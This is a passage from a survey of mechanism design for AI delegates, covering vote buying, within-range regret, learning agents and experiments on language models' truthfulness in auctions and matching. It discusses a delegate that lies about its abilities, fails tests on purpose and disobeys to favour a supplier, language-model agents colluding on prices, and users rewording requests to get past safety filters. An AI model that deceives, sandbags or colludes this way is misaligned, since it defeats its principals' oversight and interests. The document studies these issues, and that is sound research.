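Suppose five firms choose between Alder and Birch by majority vote, and each would lose $10,000 if Alder won. Alder promises $11,000 to every firm that votes for it if no more than three do, and $1 to each if four or five do. Voting for Alder is then each firm's best choice whatever the others do. If its vote is decisive, the $11,000 more than covers the loss, and if Alder would win anyway, voting for it earns the firm $1. All five vote for Alder, which pays $5 in total, and each firm is $9,999 worse off.

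This trick doesn't work under random dictatorship, because a firm that switches to Alder always gives up a 20 percent chance of Birch. That chance is worth $2,000 to the firm, so Alder has to pay more than $10,000 to win all five votes. In both cases, Alder also has to know how each firm voted. A secret ballot normally prevents this, but a delegate that can prove which program it ran can also prove how it voted.

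Agents can collude without making promises to each other. In experiments described in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents competed by repeatedly setting prices. Pairs that considered only immediate profits set prices at about the competitive level, while pairs that gave weight to future profits set them 22 percent higher. With five agents that gave weight to future profits, the increase was only 3 percent. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that collusion can arise from the way agents learn, without any communication, and that the usual definitions of resistance to coalitions don't cover this kind of collusion.

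### A parliament of moral theories

One proposal depends on delegates making deals. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, suggested a *parliamentary model* for someone unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The theories' delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

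The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, much as under random dictatorship. This gives minorities something to trade. Suppose one theory's delegates hold 60 percent of the seats, another's hold 40 percent, and the two groups disagree on two issues. For the larger group, winning is worth 10 on the first issue and 2 on the second. For the smaller group, these values are 2 and 10.

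| Procedure | Larger theory | Smaller theory |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12 | 0 |
| Proportional lottery without a deal | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Proportional lottery with a deal | 10 | 10 |

The deal has each theory's delegates vote against their own view on the issue that matters less to them. The larger theory would have no reason to agree to this under majority rule, but when the alternative is the lottery, both theories gain, and neither has to compare its values with the other's. The deal also makes both votes unanimous, so the outcomes are no longer random.

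Each side would still do better by breaking the deal. If the larger theory's delegates returned to their own view on the second issue, they would gain 1.2 and the smaller theory would lose 6. The model therefore has to assume that the delegates keep their promises. Delegates may also bluff about which issues matter to them, since those who seem to care about everything can demand more in return for their votes.

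Bostrom also proposed avoiding the drawbacks of real lotteries by having the delegates believe that the vote sets the odds, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who is only imagining the parliament can stipulate this belief, but real AI delegates could read the rules or look at past results. Once the larger group's delegates realised that the majority always wins, they would have no reason to bargain.

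## Models and measurements of people instructing their delegates

Under a strategy-proof rule, a delegate has no reason to misreport the ranking it acts on, but that ranking may not be its principal's. If the fifth firm prefers Cedar and a misleading instruction makes its delegate name Birch, this violates no theorem about the rule. Whether people have reason to be honest with their delegates is therefore a separate question.

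### What a principal can gain by misleading its delegate

Suppose a firm's delegate bids for a delivery slot in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The slot is worth $100 to the firm, and the rival's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. The best bid is $50, which wins half the time and gains $50 with each win, for an average gain of $25.

The delegate would normally bid half of the value the firm reports, but its maker has added a prudence rule that caps each bid at 40 percent of that value. If the firm honestly reports $100, the delegate bids $40, which earns an average of $24. If the firm inflates its report to $125, the cap rises to $50 and the delegate bids $50, which is the best bid.

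Dube analyses such cases in terms of *reachable actions*, the actions a principal can get its delegate to take by giving it some report. The delegate's *within-range regret* is the payoff from the best reachable action minus the payoff from the action that follows an honest report. In the example, it is $25 − $24 = $1.

Dube proves that within-range regret equals the most a principal can gain by misleading its delegate. Within-range regret is the payoff from the best reachable action minus the payoff from honesty, and the most a principal can gain by lying is the payoff from the best report minus the same amount. The two are equal because the reachable actions are exactly those that some report produces. The proof applies to any mechanism, but it treats the other delegates' behaviour as fixed.

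Honesty is best when the delegate is loyal and the set of actions it can choose from doesn't depend on the report. A loyal delegate picks the action that is best for the reported preferences, so a false report can only make it pick a different action from the same set, which cannot be better for the principal's true preferences. Under the 40 percent rule, the cap on the delegate's bid depends on the report, so the firm gains by inflating its report even if the delegate makes the best bid that the cap allows.

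A delegate can have zero within-range regret and still perform badly. One that bids $10 whatever the firm tells it earns an average of $9, and no report can improve on that, so the firm has no reason to lie to it or to use it. Dube therefore separates within-range regret from ordinary regret, which compares the delegate's action with the best of all possible actions and is $16 for this delegate. In 58 percent of 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret.

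### Restrictions that reward exaggeration

The prudence rule is an example of a restriction placed on a delegate after it has chosen its action. The table compares the rule with two other caps for the same firm.

| Cap on the bid | Bid after an honest report | Average profit | Best average profit after any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of the reported value | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 40 percent of the reported value | $40 | $24 | $25 |
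| $40, whatever the report | $40 | $24 | $24 |

Dube proves that no restriction can have all three of these properties when the principal has a single best reachable action:

- It is *binding*, meaning that an honest report no longer leads to that best action.
- It is *truthful*, meaning that honesty is still the principal's best policy.
- It is *capability-preserving*, meaning that some report still leads to the best action.

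The 60 percent cap is not binding, the 40 percent cap is not truthful, and the fixed cap is not capability-preserving. No restriction can have all three properties. Suppose the best action is still reachable (capability-preserving) and honesty is still the best policy (truthful). Then the honest report must do as well as the best action. Only one action does that well, so the honest report must lead to it, and the restriction is not binding.

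A binding restriction therefore always costs an honest principal something. Both binding caps cost the honest firm $1. The firm can recover that dollar by lying under the 40 percent cap, but it has no way to recover it under the fixed cap.

Dube applies the same reasoning to safety restrictions on language models. If a filter blocks a model's chosen output but a reworded request can still produce it, users have a reason to misdescribe what they want. If the model instead chooses the best output from a fixed set of permitted ones, users do best by asking honestly, but some outputs are unavailable. This argument is an interpretation of the theorem, and it doesn't show how easily users would find wording that gets past a filter.

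Misleading a delegate can also backfire. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, consider an agent that searches for the option with the highest reported utility after subtracting a penalty its designer attached to some options. A user who knows the penalty and the available options can inflate the report to cancel the penalty, but doing so without knowing what is available may leave the user worse off.

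For example, suppose a delegate deducts 0.4 from the score of any overseas supplier. The firm values Cedar, which is new and overseas, at 1, and Birch, which is established and domestic, at 0.7. If the manager reports these values honestly, Cedar scores 0.6 and the delegate picks Birch. To get Cedar chosen, the manager claims that any new supplier is worth an extra 0.4. But the manager doesn't know that Dogwood, a new domestic supplier worth 0.65 to the firm, has also made an offer. Cedar now scores 1 and Dogwood 1.05, so the delegate picks Dogwood, which is worth less to the firm than Birch.

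### Measurements on 25 language models

Dube tested 25 production language models from five providers as bidding agents in a first-price auction. The rival's bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, and the client's true value was 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300. Dube told each model to maximise the client's expected surplus and recorded its bids for 25 different reported values.

Dube then applied a cap that the models didn't know about, softer than the 40 percent rule above. Bids up to 40 were unchanged, and only 40 percent of any amount above 40 counted. For a client with a value of 200, the best bid is 100. If the client reported 200 honestly and the model bid 100, the cap reduced the bid to 64, and the average profit was 29.0. If the client reported 375 instead, the reduced bid was close to 100 and the profit was 33.3.

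Within-range regret was positive for every model, with averages across the five values ranging from 2.24 to 5.79. For 17 of the models the average was exactly 5.79, about 15 percent of the average profit from ideal bidding (37.5), and the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value. These models all bid half the reported value up to a ceiling of 300, so their identical results follow from that cap and are not independent findings. Some smaller models had lower regret because their bids were less accurate.

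As a check, Dube also tested five models, one from each provider, in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is optimal without a cap. The cap again made exaggeration profitable, at four of the five true values. The best report averaged 1.54 times the true value, and the average gain was 5.44.

Dube also recalculated the first-price results with a hard cap of 40 on every bid. No model's client could then gain by exaggerating, but the cap cost clients 16.2 on average.

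Making the restriction part of the delegate's choice had mixed results. When Dube offered the five models a menu of four permitted bids, four models picked the best one, which removed the incentive to exaggerate. But this was an easy test because the menu for an honest report included the best bid overall, so the restriction did not hurt an honest client. When Dube gave the models the formula for the soft cap and asked them to allow for it, two adjusted almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, which raised the average shortfall from about 5.8 to between 9.0 and 14.1.

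These results show that a restriction can create an incentive to mislead a capable delegate. Dube imposed the cap, so the results don't show that commercial models contain such restrictions. They also don't show that people would find the profitable lie, because no people took part. The tests cover only auctions. Dube notes that no one can yet certify whose interests a delegate serves. Within-range regret can be estimated by sampling a delegate's behaviour, but the estimate may no longer hold after the provider updates the model.

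### Misleading a delegate that learns

Some delegates learn from experience, which gives principals another reason to mislead them. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two users whose software agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions. Each user reports a value to their agent once. In the main case, the agent gives every possible bid a weight. After each auction, it raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, then picks its next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

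Suppose the auctions are second-price and the item is worth $40 to one user and $50 to the other. If both are honest with their agents, the $40 user almost always loses. But if that user claims a value of $100, their agent soon learns to bid more than $50 every time. The rival's agent then loses the auction no matter what it bids, so all its bids earn the same payoff. Its bids stay spread between $0 and $50, and in the simulations they averaged about $27. The user who lied wins nearly every auction and gains about $13 on average.

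In first-price auctions, the result is reversed. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, the user with the higher value wins and pays about the other user's value. The users are then effectively in a second-price auction, so neither has a lasting reason to mislead their agent.

Dube treats this reversal as a case of within-range regret. But within-range regret assumes the rival delegate's behaviour is fixed, and the $13 gain comes from changing what that delegate learns. A principal could therefore gain by misleading a delegate that has no within-range regret, if the delegate's opponents learn.

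The companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), shows that the problem extends beyond auctions. In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm has a unit cost of $50 and reports a cost to an agent that learns how much to produce. If a firm understates its cost, its agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The table scales the paper's profits so that each firm earns $100,000 when both report their true costs.

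| Reported unit costs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report $50 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First reports $37.50, second reports $50 | $112,500 | $56,250 |
| Both report $40 | $72,000 | $72,000 |

The last row is the equilibrium, so the freedom to mislead their own agents leaves both firms worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that a user may gain by misleading their agent even when one strategy is best for that user whatever the others do. This happens when the user would benefit from visibly committing to a different strategy and letting the opponent adapt, because a false report can serve as that commitment.

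### Why a weak incentive may not teach honesty

The trouble in the second-price auction arises because strategy-proofness doesn't ensure that lying lowers an agent's payoff. An agent that can reason about the rules may work out that a truthful bid is safest. An agent that learns only from payoffs needs truthful and untruthful bids to earn different amounts, but a bidder that always loses earns zero whether or not it bids truthfully.

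*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that in truthful auctions without randomization generally, if the losing bidder's agent learns no faster than the winner's, it typically never settles on truthful bids, however many auctions it takes part in. If it learns faster, it can become truthful, but a designer usually doesn't control how fast participants' agents learn.

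They solve this by making the auction *strictly* truthful, so that a bidder earns less on average from any other bid than from bidding its true value, whatever the others bid. In one such auction, a coin toss picks one of two bidders, and the item is then sold to that bidder with a probability that rises steadily with its bid. On average, this is equivalent to the earlier sale of the express-delivery slot at a randomly drawn price, with a coin toss added.

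The table shows what a bidder with a value of $40 earns on average when its rival always bids more than $40. The last column is for a mechanism that runs the second-price auction 90 percent of the time and the lottery 10 percent of the time.

| Bid | Second-price auction | Lottery | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | $0 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| $30 | $0 | $3.75 | $0.38 |
| $40 (true value) | $0 | $4.00 | $0.40 |

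Mixing in even a small share of the lottery makes the mechanism strictly truthful. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, under such a mechanism, agents of the kind studied by Kolumbus and Nisan learn to bid the value their users reported, whatever the other agents do. A user can no longer profit in the long run from distorting what a rival's agent learns, so the gain from misleading their own agent shrinks towards zero.

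The seller loses from the lottery because it sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value or doesn't sell at all. If the seller mixes it only rarely into second-price auctions, this loss shrinks but learning slows, since bidding $30 instead of $40 then costs the bidder only 2.5 cents per auction. The seller does better to run only the lottery at first, then switch to the second-price auction at a time fixed in advance. If the number of auctions grows 16-fold, the seller's total loss grows roughly eightfold with a constant mixture, but only about fourfold with the switch.

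The results assume that users' values stay the same, that agents never bid above the reported value, and that after each auction agents learn what any other bid would have earned them. Deliberate randomization is less necessary when values vary naturally, because a bidder that usually loses will sometimes face a weak rival and learn that bidding its full value is worthwhile.

### Delegates with unknown preferences

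No one can certify a delegate's loyalty, so a principal may have to design incentives for the delegate itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its capabilities. The designer asks the agent to report both, recommends an action, and sets rewards that depend on the agent's report and on what it then does. The designer can effectively ban an action by setting its reward low enough.

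In the ordinary revelation principle, participants only send reports and the mechanism determines the outcome. Here the agent also acts, so the designer needs it to be honest and obedient. Bergemann and colleagues prove that any result achievable with one round of communication can also be achieved by a mechanism in which the agent does best by describing itself honestly and then following the mechanism's recommendation.

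The rewards must also deter an agent from combining a lie with disobedience. Suppose a firm wants its delegate to choose a supplier based on delivery records, but the delegate secretly favours a supplier called Birch. The delegate might claim that it can't read the records, so that the firm tells it to name the cheapest supplier. It could then name Birch anyway. Removing the benefit of the lie alone, or of the disobedience alone, might not be enough to prevent this.

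The proof adapts the construction used for the ordinary revelation principle. The new mechanism takes the agent's description of itself, works out what such an agent would have said in the original mechanism, and recommends what it would have done next. Any combination of lying and disobedience in the new mechanism was already possible in the original, where it did not benefit the agent. This step assumes that agents can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but can't fake an ability they lack.

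The theorem assumes that the designer can commit to rewards that matter to the agent, and it guarantees only that honest and obedient behaviour is one possible equilibrium. It doesn't provide a way to detect disloyalty. A firm that already knows its favourite supplier can more simply forbid its delegate to name any other. But a firm that relies on its delegate's knowledge of the suppliers would lose the benefit of that knowledge by doing so.

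### Principals who cannot say what they want

An honest principal with a loyal delegate may still get a poor result if its instructions are incomplete. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang described earlier, an AI agent given no information about a person predicted 65 percent of their choices between gambles. Written instructions raised this by only six percentage points, and 13 of the person's earlier choices raised it by nine.

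The *revealed-preference* approach infers what people want from what they choose. In this experiment, two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided that the choices came from the more difficult questions. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with no difference for the rest.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an agent should decide for them based on their instructions or on their choices. Among those for whom one method was more accurate, 56 percent picked it, not significantly better than chance. A delegate could use both sources, but it would have to choose which to follow when they conflict. In such cases, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time, so two loyal delegates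 could act differently for the same person.

A person still has an incentive to mislead a disloyal delegate when it learns from their choices. If they know that the delegate will be more cautious than their past choices suggest, they can deliberately make riskier choices while it is learning. In Dube's terms, the choices are another form of report, and the incentive still depends on which actions those choices can make the delegate take.

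### Random dictatorship with loyal and disloyal delegates

Suppose again that the five firms use random dictatorship. The fifth firm values Cedar at 1, Birch at 0.7 and Alder at 0. Two of the other firms' delegates name Alder and two name Birch. The table compares three delegates the fifth firm might have.

| Fifth firm's delegate | Names after an honest report | Firm's expected value | Best expected value after any report |
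|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Cedar | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Names Birch unless another supplier is reported to be worth at least 0.4 more | Birch | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Always names Birch | Birch | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The manager can safely be honest with the loyal delegate. With the second delegate, the manager gains 0.06 by claiming that Birch is worth only 0.5. With the third, the manager loses nothing by being honest, because no instruction has any effect. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof in all three cases, so the firm can't tell from that property which kind of delegate it has.

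If every firm had a delegate of the second kind and found the right exaggeration, the lottery would have the same odds as with loyal delegates. Dube proves a general version of this result for rules under which each delegate has a single best action whatever the others do, provided the restriction leaves that action reachable. But a firm that stayed honest while the others exaggerated would lose out.

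Random dictatorship also avoids the problem that Kolumbus and Nisan found in second-price auctions. The fifth firm always has a one-in-five chance of being drawn, so naming Birch instead of Cedar lowers its expected payoff by 0.06 whatever the others report. An agent that learns from average payoffs can therefore learn to name its firm's favourite, and no other firm can interfere by misleading its own delegate. This applies only to first choices, because the lower places in the ranking never affect the outcome.

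The lottery limits the damage that one disloyal delegate can do, because that delegate controls only its own firm's 20 percent chance. This protection is lost if the same company supplies all the delegates. If that company favoured Cedar and all five delegates named Cedar, it would be certain to win, even though four of the five firms rank it last.

A firm that knows its favourite can detect this kind of disloyalty by checking which name its delegate submitted. Judging a delegate's bid in a first-price auction is harder, because the firm would need to know how rivals were likely to bid. But a principal that can prove how its delegate voted can more easily sell that vote, so the mechanism should let each principal check its own delegate's report without being able to prove it to others.

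## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

People often misreport their preferences even when a rule makes truth their best strategy. Random serial dictatorship goes through participants in a random order and gives each the remaining item they ranked highest. One experiment found that 60 percent of people ranked the items truthfully under this rule, and another found only 40 percent. Hoshino and colleagues cite these figures as a benchmark for their experiment, which tested whether language models do better.

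### Why people misreport

Much of the evidence comes from matching markets. Students, for example, rank schools, and each school has an order of priority among students. Four other rules appear often in this research:

- *Deferred acceptance* has each student apply to their first choice, lets each school provisionally hold its highest-priority applicant, and sends the others on to their next choice until rejections stop.
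- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* runs that procedure, finds students whose temporary place at a school displaced someone else without helping them in the end, removes those applications and runs the procedure again.
- *Top trading cycles* treats a student's high priority at a school as a right to trade, so two students with priority at each other's favourite school can swap.
- The *Boston rule* works like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final.

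Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students because a rejection from one school doesn't hurt their chances at the next. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof for them too. Under the Boston rule, a student who misses out on a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so they may do better by ranking the second choice first. Students can sometimes gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule too, but a student who doesn't know the others' preferences can't be sure that a lie will help.

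In the human experiment that Hoshino and colleagues use for their closest comparison, about 55 percent of people reported truthfully under deferred acceptance and about 70 percent under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though only the former is strategy-proof. But incentives do affect what people report. According to the review *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), nearly all experiments have found less truthful reporting under the Boston rule than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles.

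Misreporting also occurs when careers depend on the result. The programme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order, and in simulations an applicant had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying. Yet 17 percent of applicants said in a survey that they had submitted an untruthful ranking, according to Li. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23 percent of medical students submitted one. Some applicants to degree programmes rank a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

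Hoshino and colleagues mention three possible explanations: people may not realise that reporting truthfully is their best strategy, may distrust the mechanism, or may find it too complicated. In *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, Schmelzer (2018) found evidence that the choice of rule also matters. He compared random serial dictatorship with a version of top trading cycles that begins by handing out the items at random. Both are strategy-proof, but people used the truthful strategy more often under random serial dictatorship.

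In the same experiment, people who were very good or very bad at reasoning through hypothetical cases were generally more likely to report truthfully than people in between. Perhaps the best reasoners saw that truthful reporting was best, the weakest didn't try to manipulate the outcome, and those in between reasoned just enough to conclude, wrongly, that lying would help. The effect of distrust is harder to isolate, because someone who doubts that the organisers will follow the rule may submit the same false ranking as someone who misunderstands it.

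### Matching markets with language models

Hoshino and colleagues set up markets with five agents that make proposals and five that receive them, where each agent could match with only one other. The prompts described the agents as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The researchers told every agent the rules and everyone's preferences because this makes profitable lies easiest to find. They used five sets of preferences, two of which let someone gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule. They ran each combination 100 times with GPT-5.2 and 100 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

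Under each of the five matching rules, every proposer submitted one ranking. The researchers also ran two versions without a matching rule, in which the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. In one, a random draw paired the agents each round, and in the other, the proposers chose whom to approach.

The table shows how often proposers submitted their exact true ranking. The human figures come from earlier experiments that Hoshino and colleagues cite.

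| Rule | Strategy-proof for proposers | Truthful people | Truthful language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| Boston rule | No | Often untruthful | Lowest of the five |

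The comparison is most reliable for deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version, because the researchers reused the instructions and two sets of preferences from the human experiment. The models were more truthful than people under both rules. They were also more truthful under deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as theory predicts, while people were more truthful under the adjusted version. Only certain proposers could gain by lying, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that models usually passed up profitable lies.

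Under the Boston rule, models often lied, and the liars usually ended up with the same partner they would have had if everyone had been honest, or a better one. Lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule often backfired, which suggests that the models could exploit a simple loophole but not a complicated one.

Top trading cycles is the main exception to the theory. Gemini was generally less truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though only top trading cycles is strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that some agents may have failed to follow the complicated procedure or reasoned too strategically about it, but their data can't separate these explanations.

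### Rules compared with free negotiation

Random serial dictatorship produced an efficient match in at least 99 percent of trials in every setting, while free negotiation between randomly paired agents did so in at most 46 percent. Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure, which counts a match as efficient if it is ex post efficient for the proposers alone, ignoring the receivers' preferences. Random serial dictatorship ignores those preferences too, and always produces an efficient match by this measure when proposers are truthful. In negotiation, a receiver could refuse a proposer it disliked.

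Another measure, stability, takes both sides into account. A match is *stable* if everyone prefers their partner to having none, and no proposer and receiver would both rather have each other than their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60 percent for randomly paired negotiation. Random serial dictatorship does not guarantee a stable match.

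Negotiation worked better when proposers could choose whom to approach. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 agents reached efficient matches in 84 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the scenario. In most other settings, the rate was below 70 percent.

A smaller study suggests that a formal procedure can also help when two agents bargain. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

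| Procedure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Formal offers and acceptances | 76% | 84% |
| Formal messages, checked by software | 78% | 83% |

These figures are averages over completed deals, expressed as a share of the maximum. In free conversation, the agents did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. Formal messages helped the larger model find better trades, but they gave neither agent a reason to reveal its values truthfully. Both models are weak by current standards. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts.

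### Sealed bids and rising prices

Auctions give a more precise measure of truthfulness, because researchers can compare each bid with the value they assigned to the bidder. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions with three bidders and told each model to maximise its expected profit. The table shows how far bids were, on average, from those theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published statistics.

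| Bidder | Second-price | First-price | First-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 25% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 38% | 54% |

In the second-price auction, people who don't bid their true value usually bid too much. In one experiment, 67 percent bid above their value and 6 percent bid below it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually bid too little.

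GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid almost exactly its value in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, where the best bid is two-thirds of the value, it bid almost exactly that. Its truthfulness depended on the incentives, so a designer can't rely on such a model to report honestly under a rule that rewards bidding below value.

In the last column, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value. The winner tends to be someone who overestimated the value, so bidders should allow for this. GPT-5 mini still missed the recommended bid by 30 percent, though this figure comes from only 30 bids.

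Several of the same researchers tested ways to help weaker models. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed second-price auctions with ascending ones, which are obviously strategy-proof. Values ranged from $0 to $49. All four models bid too little on average, and all came closer to their values when the price rose step by step:

| Model | Average underbid, sealed | Average underbid, ascending |
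|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

Better explanations also reduced the models' errors in the sealed auction. Telling them that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one cut it to $1.29. Asking the models to predict the other bidders' behaviour, however, raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

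Under deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling them briefly that a rejection only redirects an application reduced this to 0.2 percent. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain much of their misreporting, as it may for people.

An interface designed for weak reasoners can fail with stronger ones. In Shah and colleagues' ascending auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the best strategy at the start and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids from it.

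Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction, which shows why an auditor can't tell from the winner and the price alone whether delegates bid truthfully. The highest-value bidder won in all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its value of 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, with winning bids ranging from 75 to 100. If the next-highest bid was 65, as it would be under truthful bidding in the paper's example, all these bids would have won at the same price.

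### Recall or reasoning

One possible explanation for the high rates of truthful reporting in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment is that the agents copied the preferences they were given in the prompt, which was the easiest way to report truthfully. But the same models often changed their rankings under the Boston rule, and usually gained when they did, so copying can't explain everything.

It is harder to rule out that the models were recalling published advice. The prompts didn't name the matching rules or state that truthful reporting was the best strategy, yet the models' explanations mentioned specific rules and dominant strategies. Researchers have written about deferred acceptance since 1962, and a model that recognises the procedure can follow the standard advice without working out why it is correct. Hoshino and colleagues also left GPT-5.2's reasoning setting at its default of "none",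 so the results don't show how it would behave with extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it might have followed top trading cycles better or found more of the profitable lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

If a model bases its choices on the rules, those choices should change when the rules change but not when only the wording does. Zhu and colleagues' results make it possible to check both, but only for auctions.

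GPT-4o failed the first check. In theory, each of three bidders should bid two-thirds of their value when the winner pays the highest bid, their full value when the winner pays the second-highest, and twice their value when the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 percent of its value in all three cases. Its written plans often included bidding just below its value to keep a profit margin, whatever the payment rule.

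The second check used stronger models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error was only $0.03 under the ordinary description of a second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues then described the same auction without the words "second-highest bid". In the new description, each bidder faces a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else, and pays that price if its own bid is higher.

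| Model | Effect of the new wording on the average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rose from $0.12 to $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rose from zero to $8.70 |

Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, two-thirds of its value, but the auction was second-price. Bidding two-thirds of values that average $24.50 would produce an average error of about $8.20, so the model must have used this formula in almost every auction with the new wording. If values were spread evenly between $0 and $50 and both rivals bid truthfully, a bidder with a value of $45 would earn an average of about $12.20 by bidding truthfully but only $9 by bidding $30.

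This result suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 matched the description to a familiar auction and applied the formula for it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini either worked out the incentives or recognised the auction despite the new wording. No comparable test exists for the matching rules, so Hoshino and colleagues' results could depend on recall. In their experiment, agents were about four percentage points less truthful on average in the job market than in the school and nursery markets, although the rules and preferences were the same.

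Recall may be enough for a well-known rule with a standard description, but a designer who invents a new lottery can't count on it. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a rule's properties so that models can learn from them. However, a false claim that a rule is strategy-proof could spread the same way.

The markets in these experiments were also small, since five options allow only 120 possible rankings. The agents knew everyone's preferences. Nobody had to describe their wishes to a delegate, so the experiments tested only whether the delegate reports preferences truthfully to the mechanism. None of them tested random dictatorship.

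### How language models choose between lotteries

Attitudes to risk matter most for rules that are truthful only in expectation, such as the half-price sale of the delivery slot. Language models do not consistently behave as if risk-neutral. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models and found that their choices largely tracked expected value. But when a gamble and a certain payment had the same expected value, most models took the gamble only 11 to 38 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini was an exception, taking the gamble 54 percent of the time even when its expected value was lower than the certain payment. The models showed only weak and inconsistent signs of giving losses more weight than equal gains.

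*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found no significant correlation between how models answered a risk survey and how they chose between lotteries and certain payments. Grok 4.20 was risk-tolerant on both tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro was risk-averse on both. Claude Opus 5 was risk-tolerant in the survey but cautious in the lottery choices, explaining that "expected value isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision." A delegate's description of its own attitude to risk could therefore mislead the firm using it.

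*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how risky a model thinks a situation is from how it acts on that judgement. This distinction matters for designers because a delegate that merely overestimates the danger might behave differently once the exact odds are announced, but one that dislikes risk could remain cautious.

Instructions about risk can cause misreporting even under strategy-proof rules such as second-price auctions and deferred acceptance, where a delegate's attitude to risk shouldn't affect its report. Zhu and colleagues told their four older models to act like someone who would pay only $4 for an even chance of $10 or nothing. The average error in second-price auctions rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and errors under deferred acceptance rose from 4.2 to 18.8 percent. A principal who tells a delegate to be careful might therefore get a less truthful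 report, although nobody has shown this for the strongest models.

None of these experiments used a rule that is truthful only in expectation. They show that models' attitudes to risk vary, but not whether a model would find and use the lies that such a rule rewards.

### Does economic theory fit AI better than people?

In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued in *Science* that economic models of rational behaviour could apply to AI, and that theories of how to design rules might be more relevant to AI than to people. According to a summary by Harvard's engineering school, they reasoned that well-designed algorithms make rational decisions, while people may not always do so.

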